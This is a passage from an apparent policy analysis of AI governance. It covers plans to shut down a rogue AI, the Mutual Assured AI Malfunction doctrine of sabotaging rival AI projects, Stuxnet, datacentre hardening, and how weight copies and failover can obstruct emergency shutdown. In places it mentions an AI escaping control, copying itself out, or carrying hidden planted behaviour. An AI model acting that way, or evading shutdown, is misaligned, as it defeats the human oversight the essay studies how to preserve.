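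Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Vox that he broadly agreed with Vermeer's conclusions, though he was even more sceptical about using one AI to control another. A plan could be useful even if a superintelligent AI would defeat it, because it could stop a weaker system that had escaped early or made mistakes.

A stronger objection is that a prepared shutdown is dangerous. A government could use it against protesters or political opponents, and a hacker or the AI itself might trigger it. Participants in two of the RAND runs raised concerns about security and civil rights when they discussed putting shutdown switches in large numbers of products. Requiring several independent officials to approve an order would reduce these risks but slow the response. The delay is easier to accept for Class 2 measures, where a false alarm would do the most harm, than for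 isolating a single datacentre.

Participants in all four runs also wanted a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI, set up before a crisis. A country that suddenly loses its network connections, or detects a nuclear explosion overhead, has little time to decide whether it is under attack. Its leaders would be more likely to believe an American explanation if it came through a channel both governments had used before.

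## Threats of sabotage between rival states

Participants in RAND's exercise wanted to work with China once they knew that a rogue AI was attacking both countries. Until such an AI appears, the two governments may be more afraid of each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will sabotage any rival project that threatens to make its owner dominant, and that the prospect of sabotage could deter them all from seeking dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared in March.

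### Two reasons to fear a rival's project

The argument concerns *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built and kept control of one might develop weapons no one else could match, perhaps including ways to neutralise other countries' nuclear forces. If the state lost control, the AI could threaten every country. A rival government therefore has reason to want the project stopped, even without knowing which would happen. Promises of peaceful use would not reassure it much, because nothing would force a dominant state to keep them.

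Both dangers are greatest during what the paper calls an *intelligence recursion*, when AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and design their successors. The first state to begin a recursion might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close, and people would be supervising the work less than ever. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025), a reply to critics, adds that the risk of losing control would alarm even the state's allies.

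Critics have mainly disputed the fear of domination. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that the first country to build superintelligence would necessarily dominate the others. They argue that progress might stay gradual enough for rivals to keep up, that China could probably steal the model's weights, and that nuclear powers could protect enough of their weapons to retaliate. A defender of MAIM answered in the comments that a recursion could turn even a short lead into a large gap in ability. The critics' objections don't address the fear of losing control, since an AI that escaped would be as dangerous to a close competitor as to a distant one. But a state with an equally risky project would have trouble using that fear to justify an attack.

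### From espionage to air strikes

MAIM would begin with espionage and become more violent only if milder methods failed. The paper calls attacks on an AI project *maiming attacks*.

| Step | What the attacking state does | Effect on the rival's project |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what the rival is building | None directly |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly degrades a training run, so that the finished model performs poorly | Loss of the work done since the sabotage began |
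| Overt cyberattack | Openly disrupts the computers | An interruption until engineers repair the damage |
| Physical strike | Destroys datacentres | About a week to more than a year, depending on spare chips |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens things unrelated to AI | None directly, but continuing becomes more costly |

This sequence, known as an *escalation ladder*, is meant to give the rival several chances to back down before anyone fires a missile, and to let the attacker find out whether a milder method is enough.

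The paper also proposes measures to keep the standoff from turning into a war. Governments would discuss which kinds of AI project they consider intolerable and direct their threats at those. They would build large datacentres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would let each other verify where AI chips are and what datacentres are doing, at first through espionage and later through agreed inspections. They would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival might think they were preparing a bid for dominance.

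The last measure is the strangest, because it requires a government to leave one of its most valuable assets open to attack. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a precedent. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles, and each accepted some vulnerability because a country with a good defence might have been tempted to strike first. But both countries kept missiles they could use to punish an attack, and MAIM has no equally clear means of retaliation.

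### Deterrence without retaliation

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence under MAD in one important respect. In both, a state holds back from an action because it expects the other side to make it end badly, and it can't easily remove the other side's ability to do so. The mechanisms are otherwise quite different.

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | Progress towards a dominant or uncontrollable AI |
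| What the response is for | Punishing the attack | Stopping the project before it succeeds |
| What makes it stable | Weapons that survive a first strike | AI projects that stay open to sabotage |
| The cost of waiting | Low, if enough weapons survive | Possibly very high, because the project may finish |

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable trigger, clear warning, knowledge of who attacked and near-certainty that retaliation would succeed. They find that MAIM clearly lacks four of the seven and may lack the others. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of this is irrelevant because MAIM is a form of preemption. A state would attack a project it considered an imminent threat, without waiting to be attacked first. The target would not need to know who was responsible, since the expectation of sabotage can discourage a project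 regardless of who the attacker is.

The reply answers the charge that MAIM fails as a copy of MAD, but it creates another problem, because a leader who waits under MAIM may lose the chance to act at all. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, raises this problem in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, one of the few critiques from 2026. He says the Cold War never became a direct war because neither side could gain from striking first. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could wait, since enough weapons would survive to answer a real attack.

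Anonymous sabotage also conflicts with the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state can use early attacks to tell a rival that it has crossed a line. But a government that doesn't know who sabotaged its project can't tell whose line it crossed, and if the sabotage looks like an engineering fault, the government won't know that it was a message. The saboteur would have to give up some secrecy to make its threat understood.

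Hendrycks and Khoja's example of preemption is the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. It shows that states do attack projects they fear, but it gives less reason to expect stability. The United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025 and was at war with Iran again eight months later. Iran also had no nuclear weapons or comparable means of striking the American mainland. China has nuclear weapons that can reach it, so an American president would have to weigh an attack on a Chinese datacentre very differently.

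### Seeing how close a rival is

A state can deter a dangerous project only if it can recognise one. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that neither the United States nor China could do this reliably. Chips, computing power and datacentres are fairly easy to count, but new algorithms and more efficient use of data are harder to observe and may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed far less infrastructure than leading American ones. Officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

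Arnold describes two ways the United States could misjudge China's AI development. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and sabotage the project. Or it might miss a new type of model and respond too late. Better espionage would make both errors less likely, but the spies who monitor a rival's research could also steal it, and the rival would have good reason to hide its work or spread false information about it.

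False alarms could be common even with good intelligence, because most projects would presumably be harmless. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 projects are dangerous, and analysts correctly identify 90 per cent of each kind. They would raise the alarm about 45 dangerous projects and 95 harmless ones. More than two-thirds of their alarms would be false, and they would miss five dangerous projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes war more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They argue that frightened governments would spy on each other and consider sabotage even if nobody had written about MAIM. In their view, MAIM at least gives those governments a reason to accept inspections. They also say that weak security at most AI companies already makes spying fairly easy.

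They are probably right that MAIM didn't create the problem, but that doesn't mean MAIM solves it. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis finds that the plan to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage is circular. A state needs to know which projects are dangerous before it can make a precise threat, but it is relying on the threat to get that information. It could instead threaten other assets until the rival opened its datacentres, though Abecassis doubts that a state would accept such blackmail, or that anyone could trust what the inspectors then saw. Espionage could break the circle if it revealed enough to justify a first, limited demand. The plan therefore depends on spies being good enough at the start, which Arnold doubts.

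### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks has proposed treating a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as a red line. He expects this recursive improvement to take months, which would leave time to notice and disrupt it.

Abecassis thinks this line comes too late. Some researchers think a recursion could plausibly finish before another country had identified it and decided what to do. Drawing the line earlier is difficult because AI abilities tend to improve together. A model trained to be good at programming will probably also be good at AI research, and developers can't predict exactly how good. They may also improve it considerably after training, for example by giving it better tools, so the model an inspector approved might be more dangerous than it looked.

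A government could also approach the line in small steps, which strategists call *salami slicing*. Suppose a company automates 5 per cent more of its research every month. No single month's increase would seem worth a war, but the research would be fully automated in less than two years. Wildeford and Delaney point out that nuclear deterrence never had quite this problem, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable.

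Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Laws also use deliberately vague words such as "reasonable". Governments could begin with rough limits and clarify them through talks. If a recursion proved too fast, better monitoring would let them agree on earlier limits.

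These comparisons help only up to a point. A cyberattack that blacks out a country is a recognisable event, even if nobody has said how large it must be, but automation is a matter of degree, and much of it happens for ordinary commercial reasons. "Reasonable" works in law because a court eventually decides what it means in a particular case, whereas two nuclear powers would each judge their own case. Vague limits would probably deter an open rush to superintelligence better than they would deter gradual progress towards it, which commercial competition produces anyway.

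### How much time sabotage would buy

Abecassis also argues that sabotage would only delay a determined developer. Engineers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier checkpoint if something goes wrong. An attack on hardware would probably not reach every machine before someone noticed it and switched off the rest. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He acknowledges that this is a limited sample.

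Covert sabotage could still delay a project much more than an abrupt interruption. In the earlier example of a 90-day training run, a power cut destroyed only minutes of work. Suppose instead that someone begins to degrade the run on day 20 and the engineers discover it on day 60. They would have to find and remove the cause, return to a checkpoint from day 20, and repeat 40 days of work. The delay grows the longer the sabotage stays hidden, so close monitoring and old checkpoints are the main protection.

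Sabotage may also damage trust in a model that works well. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden behaviour in an American model, or simply claim to have done so. The American military might then hesitate to use the model for anything important. A false claim would take China almost no effort, but such claims would lose their effect if China made them too often.

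#### The evidence from Stuxnet

The best-known covert attack on a strategic technology was Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant in about 2009 and 2010. Centrifuges are spinning machines that separate the uranium used in reactors and bombs. Most experts attribute the attack to the United States and Israel.

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, estimated in 2010 that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 installed centrifuges, which agrees with Abecassis's figure of 11 per cent. If the other 89 per cent had kept working normally, a year's enrichment would have taken about 12 per cent (a little over six weeks) longer.

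Estimates of the delay vary widely. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that the Obama administration's internal estimates put it at 18 months to two years, but that some experts doubted this. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown during the period of the attacks. She thought the worm might have helped Iran in the long run by making it more careful about protecting its plants.

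The high estimates must include time that Iran lost while it investigated the failures, ran the plant cautiously, or delayed installing new centrifuges, as well as the loss of the broken machines. They also depend on guesses about how fast the programme would otherwise have grown, and the governments behind the attack had an interest in believing that it had worked. The low estimates may overlook growth that would have happened without the worm. Years later, even with inspectors' counts of the centrifuges, experts could not agree whether the attack had delayed Iran by two years or hardly at all. A state that sabotaged a secret AI project would probably know even less about how much time it had gained.

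Stuxnet therefore supports Abecassis's claim that sabotage delays a project without ending it. But the delay may have helped by giving negotiators time. In 2015, after years of sanctions and negotiation, Iran accepted extensive inspections and limits on enrichment. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly want MAIM to delay the most dangerous AI projects for some years, until states can set up a system of verification.

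#### A six-month lead

In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in AI. If sabotage delayed the United States by two months, it would still be about four months ahead. The table shows how the lead would change after several such attacks.

| Attacks, each costing two months | The leader's remaining lead |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| One on the leader | 4 months |
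| One on the leader and one on the follower in reply | 6 months |
| Three on the leader | None |

A single attack would not change the states' order in the race, and retaliation would cancel its effect. A sustained campaign could remove the lead, but the attacker would have to succeed repeatedly against a victim that was now watching for sabotage.

A recursion would make the remaining months of the lead more valuable. Suppose that automated research is five times as fast as ordinary research, and that sabotage cuts the leader's head start on it from six months to four. When the follower starts, the leader will have done 20 months' worth of ordinary research instead of 30. The gap would be a third smaller than without the attack, but still larger than the original six months. To prevent a decisive lead, the attacker would have to stop the recursion from starting or keep interrupting it.

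#### Why stop if the worst outcome is a stopped project?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a 2025 RAND commentary, that the threat of sabotage might fail to deter a state even if sabotage did work. On their reasoning, continuing is the better bet, because a state that gives up its project loses it just as it would in a successful attack, while a state that continues might escape attack or finish first.

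Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Threats aimed specifically at automated research might persuade it to use less dangerous methods. The state would also have to spend money and effort protecting its datacentres, leaving less for research. If it continued to reject inspections after several limited attacks, other governments would know that it was unwilling to stop and could consider stronger action.

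The reply changes the threat from *deterrence by denial*, which makes an action less likely to succeed, to *deterrence by punishment*, which harms the state even if the action succeeds. Destroying a project is denial, while stronger action against a state's other interests is punishment. Abecassis expects that MAIM would have to rely on punishment, because delay alone is a weak deterrent to a government that believes it could win permanent security. Punishment might be more effective, but it is also more likely to start a war.

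### Targets that sabotage would miss

Sabotage works best against a project that needs one enormous datacentre. Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers might train models across many sites, or move them underground, which would make sabotage less effective. Better algorithms could also make it less effective by reducing the number of chips a project needs. An attacker can't destroy an algorithm, and would have trouble finding every group of researchers who knew it.

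Mazarr later summarised a related point from the RAND commentary, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Iran's strikes in the Gulf disabled a few of one company's many datacentres, which suggests how far such damage can fall short of stopping an industry.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced AI still needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project against all these threats would take so long that its owner would fall behind in the race. Their case is strong for the near future, since the largest training runs do need many chips. It is weaker if a smaller project can reach a dangerous level of ability,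 and R1 is some evidence that one might. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article accepted that this vulnerability might not last, and suggested that states could agree to keep their computing centralised to preserve it.

Delaney adds that a few high-altitude nuclear explosions might set back AI development by years, however widely the computers were spread. Vermeer estimates that far more would be needed, which makes this doubtful for protected datacentres, though a few might cripple the power grid. Such an attack would be nuclear war, and its consequences would be far worse than those of most of the projects it might prevent.

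The same commenter argued that stealing a model's weights is itself a kind of maiming attack, because it reduces the gap between the two states. Theft would be much less violent than bombing a datacentre, but it would address only the fear that one state will dominate the other. If the model was liable to escape human control, theft would add to the danger because two countries would then be running it.

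### The risk of war

The most serious objection is that threats of sabotage could cause the war they are meant to prevent. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr expected each government to examine the other's AI projects with near-paranoid attention, and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In Arnold's account, a government that expects an attack on its project may decide to attack first, and its rival, knowing this, may try to act even earlier.

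An attacker couldn't be sure that a limited attack wouldn't escalate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear strategy, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a datacentre would be more provocative than a cyberattack. China might reasonably prefer the possibility of American dominance to a serious risk of nuclear war, and if the United States expected China to reason this way, it would not believe China's threat of sabotage.

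Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for total dominance as the first act of aggression, possibly even an act of war, and sabotage as self-defence in response. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. An escalation ladder would give it less drastic options. They accept that few people now see building an AI as a provocation, but they expect attitudes to change, as attitudes to nuclear weapons did.

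Whether MAIM makes war more or less likely depends on whether governments would eventually attack each other's AI projects without it. If they would, rules and warnings should make the attacks smaller. If not, a doctrine of sabotage gives them a reason to prepare for attacks they might never have considered. Mazarr's reading of official opinion in early 2026 suggests that the United States and China would leave each other's projects alone. He found that American officials and AI leaders believed they were ahead and could stay there. Most reports on Chinese thinking described a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. Neither government seemed to expect a sudden defeat that might justify an attack.

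That evidence concerns general attitudes, which could change after one alarming breakthrough. It is also weak evidence about secret preparations. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and plan how to disrupt it, so governments may be able to carry out sabotage before any of them has decided on a policy for using it.

Delaney has tried to estimate how likely MAIM is to work in practice. He takes the case in which the United States leads and China attacks, and divides it into three steps:

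- a 70 per cent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone
- a 60 per cent chance, if so, that China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months
- a 60 per cent chance, if both are true, that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war

Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent, which he presents as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. However, his definition of the second step already includes a six-month delay, so the chance of that delay should be 42 per cent. The 25 per cent figure is the chance of both the delay and the United States giving way. These estimates are one researcher's judgements. Lowering each by ten percentage points reduces the chance of all three steps to 15 per cent, and raising each by ten increases it to 39 per cent, which would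 still leave MAIM more likely to fail than to succeed in this form.

### Strikes to enforce an agreement

In a 2023 *TIME* article, Yudkowsky called for air strikes to enforce an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI. His proposal is often mentioned alongside MAIM, but the attacker would have accepted the same ban, whereas under MAIM a state may attack a rival's project while continuing its own.

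The physical damage would be the same with or without an agreement, but the rival would have much better reason to back down under one. A government that stops under threat from a competitor lets the competitor take the lead, so it loses much more than it would by stopping under a ban that binds both. Delaney makes a similar point about MAIM, arguing that the United States would be more likely to escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, and more likely to negotiate if China was willing to slow down too.

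An agreement could also set limits that are easier to check. Abecassis recommends acting long before research is automated, for example by restricting the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in datacentres. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge what a model might be able to do. These limits would require everyone to give up some useful AI as well as the dangerous kind.

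Researchers at MIRI have since developed the idea into a draft treaty, published in 2025. It would limit the size of training runs and place large groups of AI chips under monitoring. A member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could take "protective actions", which might include cyber sabotage or military force. These would be a last resort, normally after measures such as trade restrictions.

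A treaty would settle what its members may do to each other, but it can't bind a country that never joined. An attack on that country's datacentre would need the same justification under the United Nations Charter as any other use of force. If the country had nuclear weapons, the attackers would face the same danger of escalation as under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). An agreement that lacked either the United States or China would therefore offer little advantage over unilateral threats. If both joined, members would rarely need to threaten a country as powerful as themselves.

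Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a possible route to such an agreement, because states are unlikely to accept a halt unless they can detect violations and prevent them from succeeding. The ability to sabotage a project could give states a way to stop violations. Threats of sabotage might also make an agreement less likely, by convincing a government that the inspectors were choosing targets for an attack.

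### Preparing to survive a rival's progress

RAND researchers have proposed alternatives that do not rely on threats against AI projects. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (April 2026), Frelinger and Mueller recommend that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid a strategic disaster however the AGI race goes and to leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

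The idea draws on the Cold War, when the superpowers built submarines and protected missile silos so that they could survive a nuclear attack and still respond. A country confident of surviving a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack the rival beforehand. Mazarr's similar proposal, *Resilient Equilibrium*, adds a formal American commitment not to attack China's AI projects, better intelligence about their progress, and continued investment so that the United States doesn't fall far behind. He would also spread out and defend AI infrastructure, and prepare the rest of society to keep working through attacks and accidents.

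This is almost the reverse of MAIM, which depends on each side's datacentres remaining vulnerable. If one country followed Mazarr's advice while the other believed in MAIM, the second might see the new defences as preparations to race. Mazarr's proposed promise not to attack is partly meant to prevent this, though he admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

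The choice between sabotage and resilience depends mainly on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, unevenly across fields, and to take years to produce real military advantages. A state that fell behind could see the danger and adapt. If a recursion produced an overwhelming advantage within months, that state might have no chance to adapt. In the gradual case, resilience would still be useful, but a doctrine of sabotage would have created a risk of war for little benefit.

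Resilience also protects less well against a rival losing control of its AI than against the rival's ambitions. The threat of retaliation may restrain a government, but it can't prevent an accident. Stronger power grids and better computer security would limit what an escaped AI could do, though perhaps not if it was far more capable than its opponents. Both sides want to prevent such an accident, so it is a more promising subject for negotiation than which of them should lead. Mazarr suggests that they begin talks with dangers neither wants, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

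## How AI developers protect their systems, and what that does to emergency shutdown

Advocates of resilience such as Mazarr want countries to spread out and defend their AI infrastructure. Companies already do some of this to avoid outages, and several governments have begun to do more since Iranian drones hit Amazon's datacentres in March 2026. These protections hinder saboteurs, but many would also make it harder for an authority, or even the owner, to stop a dangerous system.

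### Copies of the weights and spare capacity

The cheapest protection is to keep a copy of the model's weights at another site. Each extra copy makes the developer less likely to lose the model, but it also gives thieves another chance to steal it and adds to the copies an outside authority must find in an emergency shutdown. The table is based on the assumptions that each site has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in a given year, each copy has a 2 per cent chance of being stolen, and the authority has a 95 per cent chance of finding each copy.

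| Copies | Chance of losing all of them | Chance that someone steals at least one | Chance that the authority finds all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 95% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 4% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 6% | 86% |
| 5 | Practically zero | 10% | 77% |

The percentages are invented, but they show why a developer gains a great deal from a second copy and very little from a fifth. The calculation also treats site failures as independent, which the Gulf strikes showed to be doubtful for sites in the same country. In September 2026 Amazon told its Gulf customers to move their data to other parts of the world, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Thefts may not be independent either, since a thief with an administrator's password might reach every copy.

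Several backup regions may rely on the same land networks even if they are far apart, as Tae Oh, the founder of Spacecoin, points out in TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities*. He recommends satellite links, which his company promotes, but his point about shared networks is sound.

A surviving copy is useful only if the developer has chips to run it. A company with *n* equal sites that wants to maintain full service after losing *k* of them can use only (*n* − *k*)/*n* of its capacity in normal times. With five sites, it must leave 20 per cent of its capacity idle to withstand the loss of one site, and 60 per cent to withstand the loss of three.

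In October 2026, drones hit three of the five large datacentres run by Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, within a few days. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* cites a source familiar with the company's systems, who said that Yandex could manage without one datacentre, would have serious problems without two, and might lose core services without three. Few companies would pay for enough idle chips to keep running after losing three. An AI developer can free up chips more cheaply by pausing its training runs and using the training chips to serve customers.

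### Training across several sites

Spreading a training run over several sites is harder than storing copies of the weights at each one. Each site usually holds a full copy and trains it on different data. The sites then exchange the changes they have calculated to keep the copies identical.

The exchange is slow over long distances. For example, a training step might take 20 seconds, after which the sites must exchange 2.1 TB (two bytes for each parameter of a model the size of Mistral Large 4) before continuing.

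| Link between sites | Training time if sites exchange after every step | Training time if sites exchange after every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 85 times as long | 17% longer |
| 100 Gbit/s | 9 times as long | 2% longer |
| 1,000 Gbit/s | Nearly twice as long | 0.2% longer |

Real systems do better than this because they can compress the data and send it while the chips are working. Exchanging data less often saves far more time, but the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which may make the finished model worse. Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2023 that eight groups of machines could exchange results 500 times less often with no loss of quality. They used small models, so the result may not hold for the largest ones.

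Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* gives the conventional view that training the largest models requires chips placed as close together as possible, and that separating them makes training slower and more expensive. A developer would therefore probably spread its chips across several sites only if it feared an attack or couldn't get enough power at one.

Training a model across several sites can make it harder to shut down, because if every site holds all the weights, every site is also a backup. If an authority closed one of four equal sites, the other three would keep training at about three-quarters of the original speed. A developer could instead give each site a different part of the model, so that closing any one site would stop the run. That would make a shutdown easier, but it would also make the developer's project more fragile.

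### Siting, hardened buildings and air defence

Most datacentres have little protection against weapons. Dunton (2025) reports that physical security often accounts for 5 per cent or less of the cost of building a datacentre, and sometimes less than 1 per cent. Dunton was writing for the Security Industry Association, a trade body with an interest in higher security spending. Kahn notes that most existing measures, such as fences and cameras, protect against people on the ground.

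Putting a datacentre underground protects it much better, though estimates of the cost vary. Larry Hall, who owns a bunker company in Kansas, says in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) that a hardened underground building costs about twice as much as one on the surface and takes more than three years to build. An ordinary datacentre takes one and a half to three years. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a datacentre would take three to five times as long as building a standard one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

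The two estimates probably describe different projects. Hall's clients mostly want buildings smaller than the average datacentre, while Hendrycks and colleagues have the world's largest AI supercomputer in mind. Its owner would also find it very hard to add chips later.

The UAE is considering several of these protections for its planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The country would spread most of the project across a network of sites, with some buildings underground and the most sensitive military data possibly inside mountains. It would add interceptors, electronic jamming and blast-resistant concrete. The first phase, a $30 billion cluster, would go ahead with modifications. Reuters could not find out how close the plan was to approval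 or what it would cost. G42, the company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

Ukraine is also moving digital infrastructure underground, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. Russia has relied more on protecting existing sites. *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes trials of nets, metal barriers and smoke screens around important infrastructure. It also describes a leaked document in which the oil company Rosneft accepted that many such defences could not guarantee safety.

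Private air defence is at an earlier stage. Impact Drones, a San Francisco start-up, announced in August 2026 that it would develop autonomous interceptors for datacentres and other civilian sites, according to ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026). The announcement doesn't show that the interceptors will work. Companies would also need permission to shoot things down near homes and airports.

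A developer may be able to move its hardware instead. Two of Yandex's three AI supercomputers were at Sasovo, the first site that drones hit. Tom's Hardware gave them a low chance of survival in *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*, and Cyprus Mail's *Russia’s Yandex says unclear whether data centre can be restored* (2026) reported that Yandex could not yet say whether it could restore the equipment there. More than two weeks later, the company said it had moved all three supercomputers, undamaged, to new sites, according to UA.News' *Yandex has hidden its supercomputers following drone attacks*. Nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed this. If it is true, the strikes interrupted the work without destroying the chips and made them harder to find.

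Insurance pays for damage but doesn't prevent it, and ordinary property policies usually exclude war, which leaves someone other than the insurer to bear those losses. Yandex, for example, added a term to its user agreement that excludes liability for drone attacks, though it said many of its services already had similar terms. Even with enough money, rebuilding may not be possible. A specialist quoted in the same UA.News report on the Yandex strikes said a worldwide shortage of chips and other components would make it very hard to rebuild a large supercomputer.

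### Protecting the weights from theft

An attacker who can't destroy a model may still be able to steal it. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that stolen weights would let hackers replicate a model more easily and cheaply. For containment, theft is worse than the loss of a building because it creates a copy the owner can't switch off.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, provides the usual measure of protection. It defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should be able to stop.

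| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

Nevo and colleagues judged that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic repeated this judgement in February 2026 to explain why a company could not meet the strictest standards alone. The stricter protections it introduced in 2025 were aimed mainly at attackers other than states. No leading developer appears to have claimed SL5 by late 2026. Outsiders can rarely check these companies' descriptions of their own security. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gives weight security a middle rating for readiness,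 meaning it still needs significant work before it can be used in practice.

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. At 10 megabits per second, a thief would need nearly ten days to remove a terabyte-sized model, which gives staff a good chance of noticing. The limit would also slow down a model trying to copy itself out, as well as legitimate backups, so the developer would need a separate, closely guarded route for backups.

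RAND also recommends storing all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. This makes theft harder, and it makes a shutdown easier because there are fewer places to search. It also makes sabotage easier, but the table of copies suggests that two or three well-separated copies already give most of the available protection against destruction. A developer that keeps ten for convenience adds risk but gains little extra protection.

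### How redundancy obstructs a shutdown

Redundancy protects a system from the loss of any one part, regardless of who causes the loss or why. If a government seizes a datacentre to stop a dangerous AI, the work continues elsewhere, just as it would if a saboteur burned the datacentre down.

The owner can face this problem as well. Cloud services detect failed machines and automatically move their work to others, which is called *failover*. In Fox LA's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers expose cloud industry’s vulnerability*, IT professor Mike Chapple says Amazon designed its cloud to do this seamlessly. But failover software may treat a server that an engineer has deliberately switched off as failed, and start the model again at another site. To prevent this, the engineer would have to disable failover first or give the stop order through the program that assigns the work. Someone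 who doesn't know this could spend the first part of an emergency turning off machines while the system restarts on others.

An outside authority faces more obstacles, since it may need several governments to agree. Suppose a developer can run its model in four countries, and each government has an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing to a shutdown within a day. The chance that all four agree in that time is about 41 per cent. Fear of attack could make it more common to spread computers across countries. The Free Press Journal cites a report that Russian businesses are discussing datacentres in countries that Moscow considers friendly, which would put some of their computers beyond the direct reach of Russian officials.

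Strong walls and air defences hinder authorities less than redundancy does when the site is in their own country. They might make a foreign air strike fail, but they don't stop local officials from ordering the operator to let them in. Protection requirements can even increase a government's power over a site. A Russian decree of August 2026 allows the state to take temporary control of critical infrastructure whose operators have not protected it adequately. The decree shows how a government might acquire the power that Perez found missing, although it was not written for AI emergencies.

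In principle, an AI system can survive the loss of any one datacentre and still shut down when a valid order reaches all of them at once. The difficulty is deciding who can give that order and preventing anyone else from giving it. An attacker who gained control of the order could shut the system down without physically attacking the datacentres.

### Ways to have both

#### An inventory of every copy

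A developer can't delete copies of a model that it has forgotten. An inventory would record where each copy is, who can use it and which other models derive from it. A company could keep one with existing software, though this would take staff time and cause some inconvenience to researchers who like to make their own copies. The inventory would not list stolen copies, and a thief who obtained it could use it to find copies to steal.

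Encryption can make the inventory much more effective. If the developer encrypts every backup with the same key, a thief who takes a backup can't use it, and the developer can disable all the backups at once by destroying the key. The US standards agency NIST recognises this technique as *cryptographic erase*. The backups would still protect against a fire or an air strike, so the developer could keep several with little added risk from theft.

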